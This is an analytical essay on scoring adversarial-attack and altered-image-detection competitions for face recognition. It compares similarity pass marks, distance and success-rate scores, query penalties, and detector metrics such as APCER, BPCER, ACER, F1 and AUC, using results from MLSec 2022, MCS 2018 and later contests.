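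Researchers disagree about whether a better measure exists. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports an experiment in which pixel norms, SSIM and distances computed by deep networks all failed to fit human perception. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) reports better results for LPIPS, which runs both images through a neural network and compares the internal activations. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths each, LPIPS had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed the alteration.

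The two results may be compatible. The 2019 experiment concentrated on small changes, where people are often unsure, while the 2020 comparison covered a variety of attacks at different strengths. A measure can rank attacks by visibility roughly correctly and still misjudge many borderline images. If LPIPS does this, it would be more reliable for comparing entrants' averages than for accepting or rejecting a single photograph.

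### A pass mark or part of the score

A competition can set a threshold and count only the images that meet it. MCS 2018 required a minimum SSIM, and the 2017 NIPS contest set a maximum pixel change for each batch of images. Entrants can check their images before submitting them, and organizers do not have to decide how to weigh similarity against attack success.

A drawback of a pass-or-fail limit is that entrants gain nothing by staying well inside it. Bunzel and Graner's search for MLSec 2022 ignored any similarity above the pass mark of 0.5. The contest's difficulty therefore depends mostly on where the organiser sets that mark.

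For SSIM, 0.5 is very lenient. *Understanding SSIM* gives 0.99 as the level above which images are generally indistinguishable. In the LFW experiment, the majority of viewers was right 99% of the time for Square, when SSIM averaged about 0.89 (converted from the related measure that Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues report). In *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, average SSIM was 0.85 at an L-infinity limit of 8, 0.63 at 16 and 0.47 at 32. A pass mark of 0.5 would therefore accept a typical image at 16, where the researchers found clearly measurable changes to the picture's structure. This equivalence between SSIM and L-infinity limits is rough, since another attack or set of photographs would give different figures.

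Making similarity part of the score gives entrants a reason to keep improving. The organisers of the 2021 ImageNet contest did this in its first two stages, according to *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*:

Score = 100 × S_success × S_FID × S_LPIPS

S_success is the share of images that fooled the target models. The other two factors also run from 0 to 1. S_FID falls as the altered images, as a group, become statistically less like the clean ones, and S_LPIPS falls as each image becomes less like its own original. An LPIPS distance of 0.2 or less leaves the score unchanged, 0.45 multiplies it by 0.71, and 0.7 reduces it to zero. The organisers included LPIPS mainly to stop entrants from submitting unrelated pictures found online, which would be like submitting the target's photograph in a face recognition competition.

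Any such formula determines how much a higher success rate can offset a worse appearance. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time with a combined appearance factor of 0.8 gets 72 points, the same as one that succeeds 80% of the time with a factor of 0.9. Whether the two attacks should score equally depends on the application.

Multiplying an image's similarity score by its attack success score is safer than adding the two. An unaltered photograph has a similarity of 1 but fools no model, so it scores zero under multiplication but gets full marks for similarity under a simple sum. An organiser who prefers a sum can avoid this by awarding similarity points only to images that succeed.

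### Asking people to judge

For the final stage, the ImageNet organisers replaced the two appearance measures with human grading of the images that fooled the target models. Five people compared each altered image with its original and voted on whether it still showed the same thing. If the majority thought it did not, the image scored nothing. Five people also graded its quality on a five-level scale, and the organisers averaged the grades. Each successful image could earn up to one point:

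Final score = Σ S_meaning × S_quality / 5

The published scale lists level 1 as the best quality and level 5 as the worst, but the formula gives better scores to higher levels. The organisers presumably reversed the levels before adding them up.

| Team | Machine score, stage two | Final score from human grading |
|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 74.93 | 2,210 |
| GoodAdv | 57.32 | 2,114 |
| DemiguiseWoo | 63.31 | 1,861 |
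| Advers | 66.27 | 1,816 |
| fangzheng00 | 56.37 | 1,805 |

GoodAdv ranked fourth of these five on the machine score but finished second, while Advers dropped from second to fourth. The graders may not have caused the whole change, because the images were new and the teams may have changed their methods between stages.

In the final stage, Advers fooled the models with 95.48% of its 5,000 images, or 4,774, and earned 0.38 points for each. AdvRandom reports an average quality of 2.85 out of 5, which implies about 3,880 successful images at 0.57 points each. AdvRandom won despite having about 900 fewer successes because graders rated its images higher.

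Having people judge the images is expensive. At five votes per image, twenty finalists with 4,000 successful images each would require 400,000 votes on meaning and another 400,000 grades for quality. A face contest can be much smaller. With 90 images per entrant, five people would make 450 judgements per entrant on each question, and an organiser could limit the grading to the leading entries.

Wang and colleagues note that the same viewer rates the same image differently under different instructions, so the wording of the question also matters. Asking graders whether a photograph still shows the original person tests whether a clerk would accept it. Asking whether someone has edited it is stricter, because a recognisable picture can still look retouched. The identity question seems more important for an impersonation contest that models a visa office. Mixing in unaltered photographs would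 show how often graders raise false alarms.

### What happened at MLSec 2022

The face track of MLSec 2022 is a good case for studying the effects of a lenient pass mark because the organisers published their rules and detailed scores. It had 90 source-target pairs, drawn from photographs of ten celebrities. For each image, entrants saw the system's confidence that it showed the target and a score for its similarity to the original, called "stealthiness". Both ranged from 0 to 1.

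In its *Call for Contestants to Compete* (2022), CUJO AI promised points for an image that fooled the model "if the modified face looks identical to the original face". The actual rule was much weaker, since a structural similarity of 0.5 was enough, according to Adversa AI. The ranking used the sum of the 90 confidence values, with similarity only as a tie-breaker.

Pasting part of the target's face into the original photograph was enough to pass. Bunzel and Graner, who took third place this way, reached very high similarity with images they describe as "clearly different from the source". They suspected that the organisers had calibrated the measure badly, so that it covered only the area near the original face. The winner, Alexander Meinke, also started from pasted faces and then refined them. The organisers could have found this weakness by testing pasted faces before the contest opened.

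The confidence scores barely separated the leaders. The top three scored 89.999912, 89.999494 and 89.998329 out of 90. Meinke spent several hours on an improvement of 0.0005%. Entrants sent 891,640 requests to the face system, and CUJO AI reports that the winner sent the most. The ranking probably depended partly on how patient entrants were in querying the system.

Similarity varied much more. Adversa AI published both totals for five entrants, and adding them gives a different order.

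| Entrant | Official place | Confidence | Similarity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jérôme Rony | 4 | 89.984533 | 61.053852 | 151.0 |
| Bunzel and Graner | 3 | 89.998329 | 57.685751 | 147.7 |
| Alexander Meinke | 1 | 89.999912 | 54.267957 | 144.3 |
| Ryan Reeves | 6 | 89.029803 | 52.793099 | 141.8 |
| Zhe Zhao's team | 2 | 89.999494 | 48.719501 | 138.7 |

Rony moves from fourth place to first, and Zhao's team drops from second place to last. Rony scored 0.015 points lower than Meinke on confidence but 6.8 points higher on similarity, a difference over 400 times as large. The official ranking did not reward the extra similarity. Zhao's team averaged a similarity of 0.54 per image, just above the pass mark, as the rules encouraged.

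The top of the new order could easily change. Bunzel and Graner's own paper gives their final totals as 89.996278 and 61.19255, which add up to 151.2, slightly more than Rony's total. Those figures would still have earned them third place on confidence. The fifth-place entrant is missing because Adversa AI gave no figures for that entry.

The table also doesn't show who would have won if the organisers had announced the sum as the rule, since entrants would have worked towards it. Bunzel and Graner found that one version of their method could gain about 20 points of similarity while losing about 0.03 in confidence. That would have brought its sum to roughly 168, far above any in the table. Adding similarity to the score would have spread the entrants out, but it would also have rewarded pasted faces even more, because the similarity measure was faulty. CUJO AI suggests using the stealthiness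 score more in a future contest, which would help only if the measure penalised pasted faces.

Adversa AI drew sweeping conclusions from the contest, including that facial recognition "cannot resist evasion attacks" and that AI algorithms are "vulnerable by design". The company prepared the face challenge and also sells security testing, and its review of the results ends by inviting readers to book a product demonstration. This commercial interest doesn't invalidate the scores, and several entrants published accounts of how they obtained them. But the scores come from one system that recognized only ten faces, allowed unlimited queries and accepted visibly altered pictures. They are good evidence that this system was easy to fool under those conditions, but only weak evidence about facial recognition in general.

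Adversa AI also concluded that adversarial examples, meaning images altered with changes computed against a model, gave better overall results than deepfakes and were hard to detect. The contest did not test detection beyond the similarity check, and its results don't clearly favour adversarial examples. Rony and Zhao's team both used them, but Rony had the highest similarity in the organisers' figures and Zhao's team had the lowest. Bunzel and Graner used none in their final entry and beat Rony on confidence and, by their own figures, on similarity.

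## Scoring attacks on a fixed system

When all entrants attack the same system, the organiser has to turn each entrant's altered images into a single score. MLSec 2022 used the system's confidence that the image showed the target person, which suits a system that chooses from a fixed list of people. If the system compares embeddings instead, the organiser can either count the attacks that cross the match threshold or measure how close the altered images' embeddings are to the target's.

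Let x′ᵢ be the i-th of N altered images, tᵢ the embedding of its target, scaled to length 1, and τ the similarity threshold. For impersonation, the two scores are

Success rate = (number of images with f(x′ᵢ) · tᵢ ≥ τ) / N

Mean distance = (1/N) Σ ‖f(x′ᵢ) − tᵢ‖

Yang and colleagues use the success rate, as does *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* (2023). MCS 2018 used the mean distance, and lower scores were better.

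The success rate estimates how often an attacker would get in. A near miss adds nothing to it, and going well past the threshold adds no more than just crossing it. With the mean distance, equal movements count equally wherever they occur. Moving an embedding from a distance of 1.41 to 1.31 earns as much as moving it from 1.05 to 0.95, although with a threshold of 1.0 only the second move gets the attacker in.

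The two scores can therefore rank attackers in opposite orders. Here two invented attackers each submit five images.

| Attacker | Distances to target | Mean distance | Successes below 1.0 | Successes below 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94, 0.96, 0.98, 1.41, 1.41 | 1.14 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1.02, 1.04, 1.05, 1.06, 1.08 | 1.05 | 0 | 5 |

B wins on mean distance even though it has no successes at a cut-off of 1.0. At a cut-off of 1.1, B also wins on success rate. An organiser who prefers success rates therefore still has to justify the choice of cut-off.

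For evasion, the organiser also has to choose which photograph to compare with the altered one. Yang and colleagues use a second photograph of the same person. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* uses the original photograph that the attacker altered. Comparing with the original makes evasion look harder than it is, because the similarity starts at 1, while two different photographs of one person start lower. Using a second photograph is more realistic, because a real system normally holds a different photograph from the one the attacker alters.

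### MCS 2018

The organisers of MCS 2018 supplied 1,000 pairs of people, a source and a target, with five photographs of each person. The second-place team, atmyre, mortido and colleagues, lists these files with its published code. Entrants had to alter all five source photographs in every pair, 5,000 images in total, while keeping an SSIM of at least 0.95 with the originals. They could run any image through the black box to get its 512-number descriptor, and they also received a million other photographs with precomputed descriptors.

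The score was the average distance from the altered images' descriptors to the centre of the target's five descriptors, according to *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, the winning team's paper. The winning score was 0.928.

The organisers explained the final stage in *On timeline and submission per day* (grip, 2018), a forum thread started by the team that later won. The stage lasted 24 hours, and each team could submit once. If a team submitted nothing, the organisers used its latest earlier entry, even if another had scored better. Teams also had to send the code that generated their final images. Allowing only one submission normally stops entrants from trying many versions and keeping the luckiest. It was a weaker safeguard here because entrants ran the black-box program on their own computers, and the second-placed team's code includes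 a script for evaluating an entry before submission.

The winning team's paper confirms that the descriptors had length 1, so a distance d corresponds to a cosine similarity of 1 − d²/2.

| Case | Distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated faces, approximately | 1.414 | 0 |
| Baseline | 1.407 | 0.010 |
| 14th of 132 teams | 1.404 | 0.014 |
| Winner | 0.928 | 0.57 |
| Same person, on average | 0.903 | 0.59 |

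The conversion requires the target's centre to have length 1 as well, but an average of five descriptors is shorter than that unless rescaled. Without rescaling, unrelated faces would have been about 1.29 apart, so the baseline of 1.407 suggests that the organisers either rescaled the centre or averaged the distances to the five descriptors. Because the formula squares the distance, converting an average distance can overstate the average similarity but never understate it.

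Milton's entry placed 14th. On average, his altered images resembled their targets hardly more than a stranger's photograph would, though a few may have succeeded. If unaltered images would have scored 1.414 and the entire improvement came from images that reached a distance of exactly 1.0, about 120 of the 5,000 reached that distance, but if the improvement was spread evenly, none did. An entry could therefore place as high as 14th without a single successful impersonation.

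The 118 teams below Milton did no better, so the contest ranked about nine-tenths of the field by differences that had almost no practical meaning. A success rate would have put most of these teams at or near zero, which would have described the danger better but given struggling entrants no sign of progress. An organiser can show the mean distance during the contest so that entrants can track their progress, and use the success rate for the final result.

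Stating which distance the score uses also matters. MCS 2018 used the plain distance, while Yang and colleagues use the squared distance D, for which the similarity is 1 − D/2. Applying that formula to a plain distance of 1.404 would give a similarity of 0.30, which is above the ArcFace threshold of 0.28, so a failed attack would look like a match.

### How often the winning attack succeeded

The number of images that crossed a given threshold can't be calculated from a mean of 0.928. After the contest, the winning team built a replica of the system and counted successes at two distance thresholds, keeping the SSIM limit of 0.95. The table includes the contest entry, the team's improved version and two methods by other researchers.

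| Method | Success below 1.0 | Success below 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Improved version | 95.80% | 83.52% |
| Contest entry | 66.68% | 39.88% |
| NAttack | 64.08% | 35.20% |
| IGE-QR-RG | 16.44% | 4.66% |

Tightening the cut-off by a tenth lowered the contest entry's score by 27 percentage points but did not change the methods' ranking. The cut-off seems to have affected the measured size of the threat more than the ranking.

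The team based its cut-offs on the average same-person distance, so the false match rate at either one is unknown. Both look strict. A distance of 1.0 corresponds to a similarity of 0.50, which is higher than the threshold Yang and colleagues computed for any of their 15 models, although MCS 2018 used a different network. At 0.9, the system would probably reject a large share of genuine pairs. The success rates may therefore understate how often these images would fool a system at a more typical threshold.

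These rates are also shares of photographs, but an attacker who has five photographs needs only one to work. If the contest entry succeeded on 67% of photographs, it succeeded at least once for between 67% and 100% of the source people. If the attacker can choose which photograph to upload, the share of people with at least one successful photograph would be the better measure.

### Setting the threshold

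The size of the effect is easier to see with thresholds tied to false match rates. Suppose ten altered images have ArcFace distances from their targets of 0.48, 0.54, 0.58, 0.61, 0.64, 0.67, 0.70, 0.73, 0.75 and 0.81. The first three thresholds in the table are the published ArcFace figures given earlier. The last is a rough estimate that extends their trend, a drop of 0.07 for each tenfold reduction in false matches.

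| False match rate | Distance threshold | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.76 | 9 of 10 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.69 | 6 of 10 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.62 | 4 of 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 0.55 | 2 of 10 |

The same images succeed 90% of the time at the first setting and 20% at the last, so a success rate is almost impossible to interpret without the false match rate.

Researchers choose the match threshold in different ways. *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes* sets each model's threshold at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. Yang and colleagues use each model's optimal threshold on LFW, which takes both false matches and false non-matches into account and is probably laxer than a bank would choose.

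Their results seem to reflect this choice. They conclude that impersonation is harder than evasion, but when they measured attacks with full access to the model, the typical alteration needed for impersonation was smaller than the one needed for evasion on 14 of the 15 models, all except FaceNet. A lax threshold would help explain this pattern, since it leaves an impersonator less distance to cover and an evader more.

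Thresholds can differ far more between commercial services than between the 15 models. Yang and colleagues also tested two such services, whose thresholds were 0.326 (Microsoft) and 51.23 (Tencent). Averaging raw scores from the two would be meaningless, but an organiser can compare success rates once both run at the same false match rate.

The threshold should be set using clean photographs. Suppose an organiser mixes 100 impersonation attempts with 1,000 clean different-person pairs, then picks a threshold that gives a false match rate of 1 in 1,000 over all of them. Only one of the 1,100 pairs may match, so at most one attack can succeed, however good the attacks are.

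Even a rough estimate of a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000 requires about ten million clean pairs. Taking one photograph of each person in LFW gives about 16.5 million different-person pairs, but the pairs share photographs, so the estimate is less certain than it would be with 16.5 million independent pairs.

The organiser should fix the threshold before seeing any entries and publish it with both of its error rates. Otherwise the choice of threshold could decide the winner, as it does for A and B. Publishing it does encourage entrants to stop as soon as an image passes, and such images may fail at a slightly stricter threshold. Reporting the success rate at several thresholds would reveal this, and would also let a bank or a phone maker find the rate at the threshold closest to its own.

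The limit on how much an attack may alter an image affects the success rate just as strongly. The MCS winners repeated their experiment with a much looser limit, based on pixel error instead of SSIM. At a cut-off of 1.0, the success rate of IGE-QR-RG rose from 16% to almost 100%. Yang and colleagues plot the success rate against the size of the permitted change, so that the result doesn't rest entirely on one limit.

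### Charging for queries

Two attackers with the same success rate may pose very different threats if one needs ten attempts and the other ten thousand. In the replica of MCS 2018, the winning entry averaged 11,883 queries per successful image at a cut-off of 1.0, or about 40 million queries over the roughly 3,300 successful images. The contest score ignored the number of queries. The organisers could hardly have counted them while the black box ran on entrants' own machines, since counting queries requires hosting the model.

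A query count leaves out some of what the attacker learns. MCS 2018 gave competitors a million descriptors, the equivalent of a million queries they did not have to make, and atmyre and colleagues trained several surrogates on those descriptors. Queries to a surrogate are not counted under any rule, which is realistic as long as a real attacker could build a similar surrogate.

The obvious approach is to subtract a penalty from the score for each query, but the size of the penalty is hard to choose. At MLSec 2022, which ignored queries in its ranking, a penalty of one-millionth of a point per query would have moved the fourth-placed entrant, with a few hundred queries, ahead of the third-placed team, with about 18,000. It might well have also reversed the top two, who were only 0.0004 points apart. The runner-up made the second-fewest requests, according to Adversa AI, while the winner made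 the most. When scores are this close, almost any penalty makes the ranking depend mainly on query counts.

Using query counts only to break ties avoids having to decide how many queries a successful attack is worth. The phishing track of MLSEC, where entrants altered web pages, worked roughly like this. According to one team's account on Securelist, the aim was to fool as many of seven detectors as possible with the fewest queries. A detector counted as fooled when it gave a probability of phishing below 0.1. Once a page had passed, further queries could only hurt the entrant, so nobody had a reason to keep lowering the probability.

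With 5,000 images, however, two entrants will rarely have exactly the same success rate, so a tie-break will rarely apply. In a large contest, publishing success rates at several query limits is more practical.

### Failed and missing attacks

Average query counts mislead if they leave out failures. Suppose one attacker succeeds on four of ten images with 100 queries each, and another succeeds on all ten with 400 each. Averaging only the successes makes the first attacker look four times as efficient. If attacks are capped at 1,000 queries and each failure counts as 1,000, the averages are 640 and 400, and the second attacker ranks higher.

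In the MCS replica, at a cut-off of 0.9, the contest entry succeeded on 39.88% of images under the SSIM limit, with an average of 14,550 queries. Under the looser limit, it succeeded on 97.20%, with an average of 59,440. The average rose because it included difficult images that the first had left out, not because the method had become less efficient. The winning team marks query averages as possibly too optimistic where many attacks failed. Published comparisons of query counts need the same caution.

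Leaving out failures distorts distance scores too. If attacker A in the first example withheld the two images at 1.41, A's mean distance would fall from 1.14 to 0.96 and A would beat B. The organiser should therefore fix N in advance and give every missing image a value. For a success rate, a missing image counts as a failure. For a distance score, the distance of the unaltered photograph is a natural choice, since an entrant can always achieve it by submitting the original. An image that breaks the limit on alteration can be given the same distance.

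Some organisers treat failed attacks more harshly. The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge scored attacks by the median size of the change they needed, and AIcrowd's *challenge rules* replaced a failed attack with a worst-case one. A few extreme values barely move a median, but if the sizes were averaged instead, a single corrupted file could lower an entrant's score more than a genuine failure would.

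MCS 2018 also rejected whole entries over faulty files. Entrants had to submit descriptors along with their images, and in *Welcome* the organiser, oleggrinch (2018), told one entrant that their entry had been discarded because the two didn't match. The entrant then found the problem. Such a check is essential if the score depends on descriptors that entrants supply, since anyone could otherwise submit the target's own descriptors and get a distance near zero. If the organiser instead computes the descriptors from the submitted images, entrants can't cheat this way or submit mismatched descriptors by mistake, and doing so for 5,000 small images takes little computation.

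## Scoring detectors of altered images

In a detection contest, the organiser supplies the images and entrants submit software that sorts them into clean and altered. Each detector scores how much an image looks like an attack and flags the image if the score passes a threshold. At a visa office, missing an altered photograph lets an attacker through, while flagging a clean one delays an honest applicant. The organiser has to decide how to weigh these errors.

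### Five measures

Three of the usual measures come from the testing of anti-spoofing systems, where a genuine user's attempt is a "bona fide presentation" and a spoofing attempt is an "attack presentation":

Attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = attack images passed as clean / all attack images

Bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = clean images flagged as attacks / all clean images

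Average classification error rate (ACER) = (APCER + BPCER) / 2

F1 combines precision, the share of flagged images that are attacks, with recall, the share of attack images that the detector flags. Recall equals 1 − APCER.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The last measure needs no threshold. The ROC curve (receiver operating characteristic) plots the share of attack images flagged against the share of clean images flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it (AUC) equals the chance that a random attack image scores higher than a random clean one. For m attack images with scores aᵢ and n clean images with scores cⱼ,

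AUC = (number of pairs with aᵢ > cⱼ) / (m × n)

where a tie counts as half a pair. A perfect detector gets 1 and guessing gets 0.5.

Suppose a detector scores three attack images 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and four clean images 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and the threshold is 0.5. It misses one attack and flags one clean image, so APCER is 33%, BPCER is 25%, and their average, ACER, is 29%. F1 is 0.67. The attack image scores higher in 11 of the 12 attack-clean pairs, so AUC is 0.92.

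Raising the threshold to 0.65 stops the detector from flagging the one clean image it had flagged. BPCER falls to zero and F1 rises to 0.80, but AUC stays the same. If the organiser instead keeps the threshold at 0.5 and adds four more clean images with the same scores as the first four, only F1 changes, dropping to 0.57 because the detector now raises two false alarms.

| Measure | Depends on the threshold | Depends on the ratio of attack to clean images | Depends on the mix of attack methods |
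|---|---|---|---|
| APCER | Yes | No | Yes |
| BPCER | Yes | No | No |
| ACER | Yes | No | Yes |
| F1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUC | No | No | Yes |

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, also depends on the ratio of attacks to genuine cases. *LivDet2025* (Orrù, Micheletto and colleagues, 2026) reports on a fingerprint contest in which one detector accepted 96.2% of the fake prints as real and still had an accuracy of 60.9%. Only two-fifths of the test cases were attacks, so a detector could get most answers right by accepting almost everything.

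### The 2025 detection track

Tremoço and colleagues ranked the five entries in the 2025 Adversarial Attack Challenge by the sum of their ranks on four measures. The table adds ACER, calculated from the published error rates.

| Entry | APCER | BPCER | F1 | AUC | ACER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.19% | 3.47% | 0.9670 | 0.9995 | 1.8% |
| BioLab-1 | 0.16% | 16.98% | 0.8597 | 0.9992 | 8.6% |
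| Team-Roma | 8.73% | 0.43% | 0.9502 | 0.9888 | 4.6% |
| Polish Samurai | 0.49% | 15.21% | 0.8708 | 0.9967 | 7.9% |
| SaeidUCC | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0.4661 | 50% |

BioLab-0 won with PerturbationNet, a small neural network designed to detect the fine traces that an alteration leaves in the pixels. Unlike the other entrants, the team trained its network to recognise each of the ten supplied attack methods as a separate class. The final score was the sum of the scores for the ten attack classes.

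BioLab-1 used the same design with a different training length and threshold. The two entries had almost the same AUC, but BioLab-1 flagged nearly five times as many clean images, and its APCER was only 0.03 percentage points lower. Most of the gap between them therefore probably comes from the threshold.

SaeidUCC's detector labelled every image as clean, so it raised no false alarms and ranked first on BPCER. In their discussion, Tremoço and colleagues credit Team-Roma with the lowest BPCER, which is a sensible reading but contradicts their own table. A different threshold would hardly have helped SaeidUCC, since its AUC of 0.4661 is slightly worse than guessing. An organiser who ranks entries on BPCER can avoid rewarding such a detector by also setting a maximum APCER.

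Team-Roma's detector had a serious weakness that is not apparent from its overall AUC of 0.9888. Against grid occlusion, which draws black lines across the face, its AUC was only 0.7730, while the BioLab and Polish Samurai detectors stayed above 0.93. If the clean images are the same for every attack method, the overall AUC is the average of the methods' AUCs, weighted by their numbers of images. Since no AUC can exceed 1, grid images then made up at most (1 − 0.9888) / (1 − 0.7730), or 4.9%, of the attacks. With equal weight for all four methods, Team-Roma's AUC would have been at most 0.94.

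Tremoço and colleagues also blame the grid for Team-Roma's high APCER, but the grid can explain only part of it. Even if the detector missed every grid image, those misses would account for at most 4.9 points of the 8.7% APCER. At least 3.8 points came from methods whose images the detector separated from clean images almost perfectly. A lower threshold would probably have caught many of those missed images with few extra false alarms.

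### Working out the mix of images

The organisers did not disclose the ratio of attack to clean images in the detection test, but the published figures reveal it because F1 depends on it. Write A for APCER, B for BPCER and r for the number of attack images per clean image. Then

F1 = 2(1 − A)r / (2(1 − A)r + B + Ar)

and solving for r gives

r = F1 × B / (2(1 − A) − F1 × (2 − A))

The ratio of attack to clean images, calculated from the results table, is 0.524 for both BioLab entries and for Polish Samurai, and 0.514 for Team-Roma. Rounding in the published figures can explain the difference. SaeidUCC's F1 is zero at any ratio, so it can't be used in this calculation. The test therefore had about one attack image for every two clean ones, though the organisers have not confirmed this.

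The ratio is hard to reconcile with the size of the private set. Using all 264,000 attacks would require about 504,000 clean images, but the 111,000 clean pairs contain at most 222,000. The organisers may have used only some of the attacks for this track, or counted clean images more than once.

The same formula gives the F1 each detector would have had at other ratios if its error rates stayed the same. Brackets show ranks among the four working detectors.

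| Entry | 1 attack per 100 clean images | Contest ratio (about 0.52) | 10 attacks per clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLab-0 | 0.37 (2) | 0.967 (1) | 0.997 (1) |
| Team-Roma | 0.78 (1) | 0.950 (2) | 0.954 (4) |
| Polish Samurai | 0.12 (3) | 0.871 (3) | 0.990 (3) |
| BioLab-1 | 0.11 (4) | 0.860 (4) | 0.991 (2) |

Team-Roma falls from second to fourth when there are ten attacks per clean image, and would be fourth with only two. It would overtake the winner if there were fewer than about one attack for every three clean images. A visa office presumably receives far more clean images than altered ones, so the first column is probably the most realistic. At that ratio, BioLab-1 would raise about 17 false alarms for every real attack. An organiser who uses F1 should at least publish the ratio of attacks to clean images and explain why it suits the application.

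### Fixing one error and comparing the other

A detector's operator often knows how much of one type of error they can tolerate. The organiser can then set each entry's threshold to produce that error rate and rank the entries by the other error rate. Busch (2024), in *Presentation Attack Detection*, recommends fixing APCER and comparing BPCER. BPCER20, for example, is the share of genuine users flagged when one attack in 20 passes, and BPCER100 is the share when one in 100 passes. Busch advises against summarising a detector by its equal error rate or by its half-total error rate, which, like ACER, averages two error rates.

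*Deep Models and Shortwave Infrared Information to Detect Face Presentation Attacks* (2020) instead fixes BPCER at 1% and reports APCER. That suits a busy service that can inconvenience only a few genuine users, while fixing APCER suits a border agency or a bank that has set a limit on successful attacks. With either method, entrants submit scores instead of decisions, so a badly chosen threshold no longer lowers their ranking.

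Scoring detectors at a fixed error rate instead of by average classification error rate (ACER) can change a ranking considerably, as the results of four teams show in a 2019 contest on detecting printed photographs held up to a camera. The organisers ranked 12 teams by the share of genuine faces accepted when one attack in 10,000 passed. *Review of Face Presentation Attack Detection Competitions* (Yu, Komulainen and colleagues, 2021) gives both this score and the ACER.

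| Team | ACER | Place by ACER | Genuine faces accepted | Official place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionLabs | 0.08% | 1 | 99.87% | 1 |
| Hahahaha | 0.68% | 7 | 93.16% | 4 |
| VisionMiracle | 0.39% | 4 | 87.21% | 7 |
| AI4all | 0.63% | 6 | 25.06% | 11 |

AI4all had a lower ACER than Hahahaha, but at the strict setting it would have rejected three-quarters of genuine users. ACER does not reflect this because it measures the detector's errors at a single, laxer threshold.

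Fixing the share of attacks that may pass at a very low rate requires many attack images. The published error counts imply about 40,000 in that test, so a rate of one in 10,000 lets only four through. A few unusual images could therefore have changed a team's threshold and its ranking. A fixed rate can also be too lenient. In a 2020 contest, the three leading teams all accepted every genuine face when one attack in 200 passed, and only a stricter rate separated them.

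### Competitions that rank by ACER

Three of the five competitions that Yu and colleagues review ranked entrants by ACER. The organisers of one, held in 2020, chose the metric because earlier papers and contests had used it. According to *Diff-IrisPAD* (2026), a paper on detecting fake irises, the relevant international standard deprecated ACER in 2017, but researchers still report it to compare results with earlier work.

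The organiser of an ACER contest also has to choose a threshold. In the 2020 contest, the organisers set each entry's threshold where its two error rates were equal on a validation set, then applied it to the test images. This stops entrants from choosing a threshold after seeing the test results, but the threshold may work poorly if the test contains different attacks. A 2021 contest, LivDet-Face, required scores from 0 to 100 and fixed the threshold at 50, leaving entrants to adjust their scores to fit.

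Yu and colleagues conclude that contests need to rethink the ranking measure. In the 2020 track for ordinary colour images, Yu's own team came second with an ACER of 4.84%, ahead of a team with 9.28%. But the other team accepted significantly more genuine faces when detectors were set to let through one attack in 1,000. The criticism carries some weight because Yu's team benefited from being ranked by ACER.

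ACER also has two versions, one that pools all the attacks and one that uses the error rate for whichever attack type succeeds most often. *A Survey On Anti-Spoofing Methods For Face Recognition with RGB Cameras* (2020) defines APCER the second way. LivDet-Face published error rates for each attack type, so its results can be recalculated. On still images, Fraunhofer IGD won with an ACER of 16.5% against CLFM's 18.7%. Fraunhofer did worst on photographs shown on a laptop screen, missing 45% of them, and CLFM did worst on silicone masks, missing 35%. Using those rates, CLFM would win with an ACER of 29.4% against Fraunhofer's 30.2%.

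Scoring entries by their worst attack type would also have swapped the top two on video. FaceMe, the video winner, did worst on medium-quality 3D masks, missing 45% of them, but the test had only about a dozen such videos. An organiser who scores this way needs enough examples of each attack type, or the ranking may depend on a handful of them.

### The UniAttackData+ challenge

The UniAttackData+ challenge of 2025 combined masks and printed photographs with digital attacks, including 16 kinds of adversarial alteration. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *UniAttackData+* that entrants trained on relatively simple attacks and were tested on more sophisticated ones. Of 137 teams, 12 reached the final. The organisers ran the submitted code and ranked the entries by ACER. They set the threshold at the equal error rate from the development phase and used AUC as a secondary measure.

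| Team | Place | ACER | AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facevengers | 1 | 0.144% | 99.93% | 99.71% |
| TeleAI | 2 | 0.178% | 99.99% | 99.64% |
| AKLab | 3 | 0.53% | 99.46% | 99.97% |
| bklzhn | 4 | 2.10% | 97.90% | 98.93% |

Scores varied widely, and the last-placed team had an ACER of 32.81%. Among the leading teams, TeleAI would have ranked first by AUC and AKLab by accuracy.

Judging by AKLab's results, very few genuine faces probably separated the leaders. AKLab got only 0.03% of the answers wrong, yet its two error rates add up to 1.06%. If attacks heavily outnumbered genuine faces in the test, as they did in the full dataset, nearly all of that 1.06% must be BPCER. Ma and colleagues do not give the number of genuine faces in the test, but AKLab's method labelled 100 images as genuine, so there were probably about that many. One percent of 100 is a single face, so AKLab would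 probably have won if it had accepted one more genuine face. With 100 genuine faces, each one wrongly rejected adds 0.5 percentage points to ACER, about 15 times the gap between first and second place. An organiser who uses ACER therefore needs many genuine faces as well as many attacks.

AKLab's approach also took advantage of having the whole test set at once. The team compared the test images with 13 known genuine faces and labelled the 100 closest as genuine. A detector at a bank has to judge each face as it arrives, without seeing later ones. Running submitted software on one image at a time would rule out this kind of ranking.

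Ma and colleagues also list an equal error rate for each team, but these rates can't come from the same images as the ACERs. At any threshold, at least one of the two error rates is as large as the equal error rate, so their average, the ACER, is at least half the equal error rate. Facevengers' equal error rate of 6.22% would imply an ACER of at least 3.1%, over 20 times the published ACER. The equal error rates may come from the development phase. A results table should state which images were used for each column.

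### Whether the ISO measures suit altered images

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) defines APCER and BPCER for testing systems that detect attacks made at the camera or sensor, such as a mask or a fake fingerprint. The standard excludes all other attacks, including digitally altered image files submitted directly, although Tremoço and colleagues cite it as a model for their measures.

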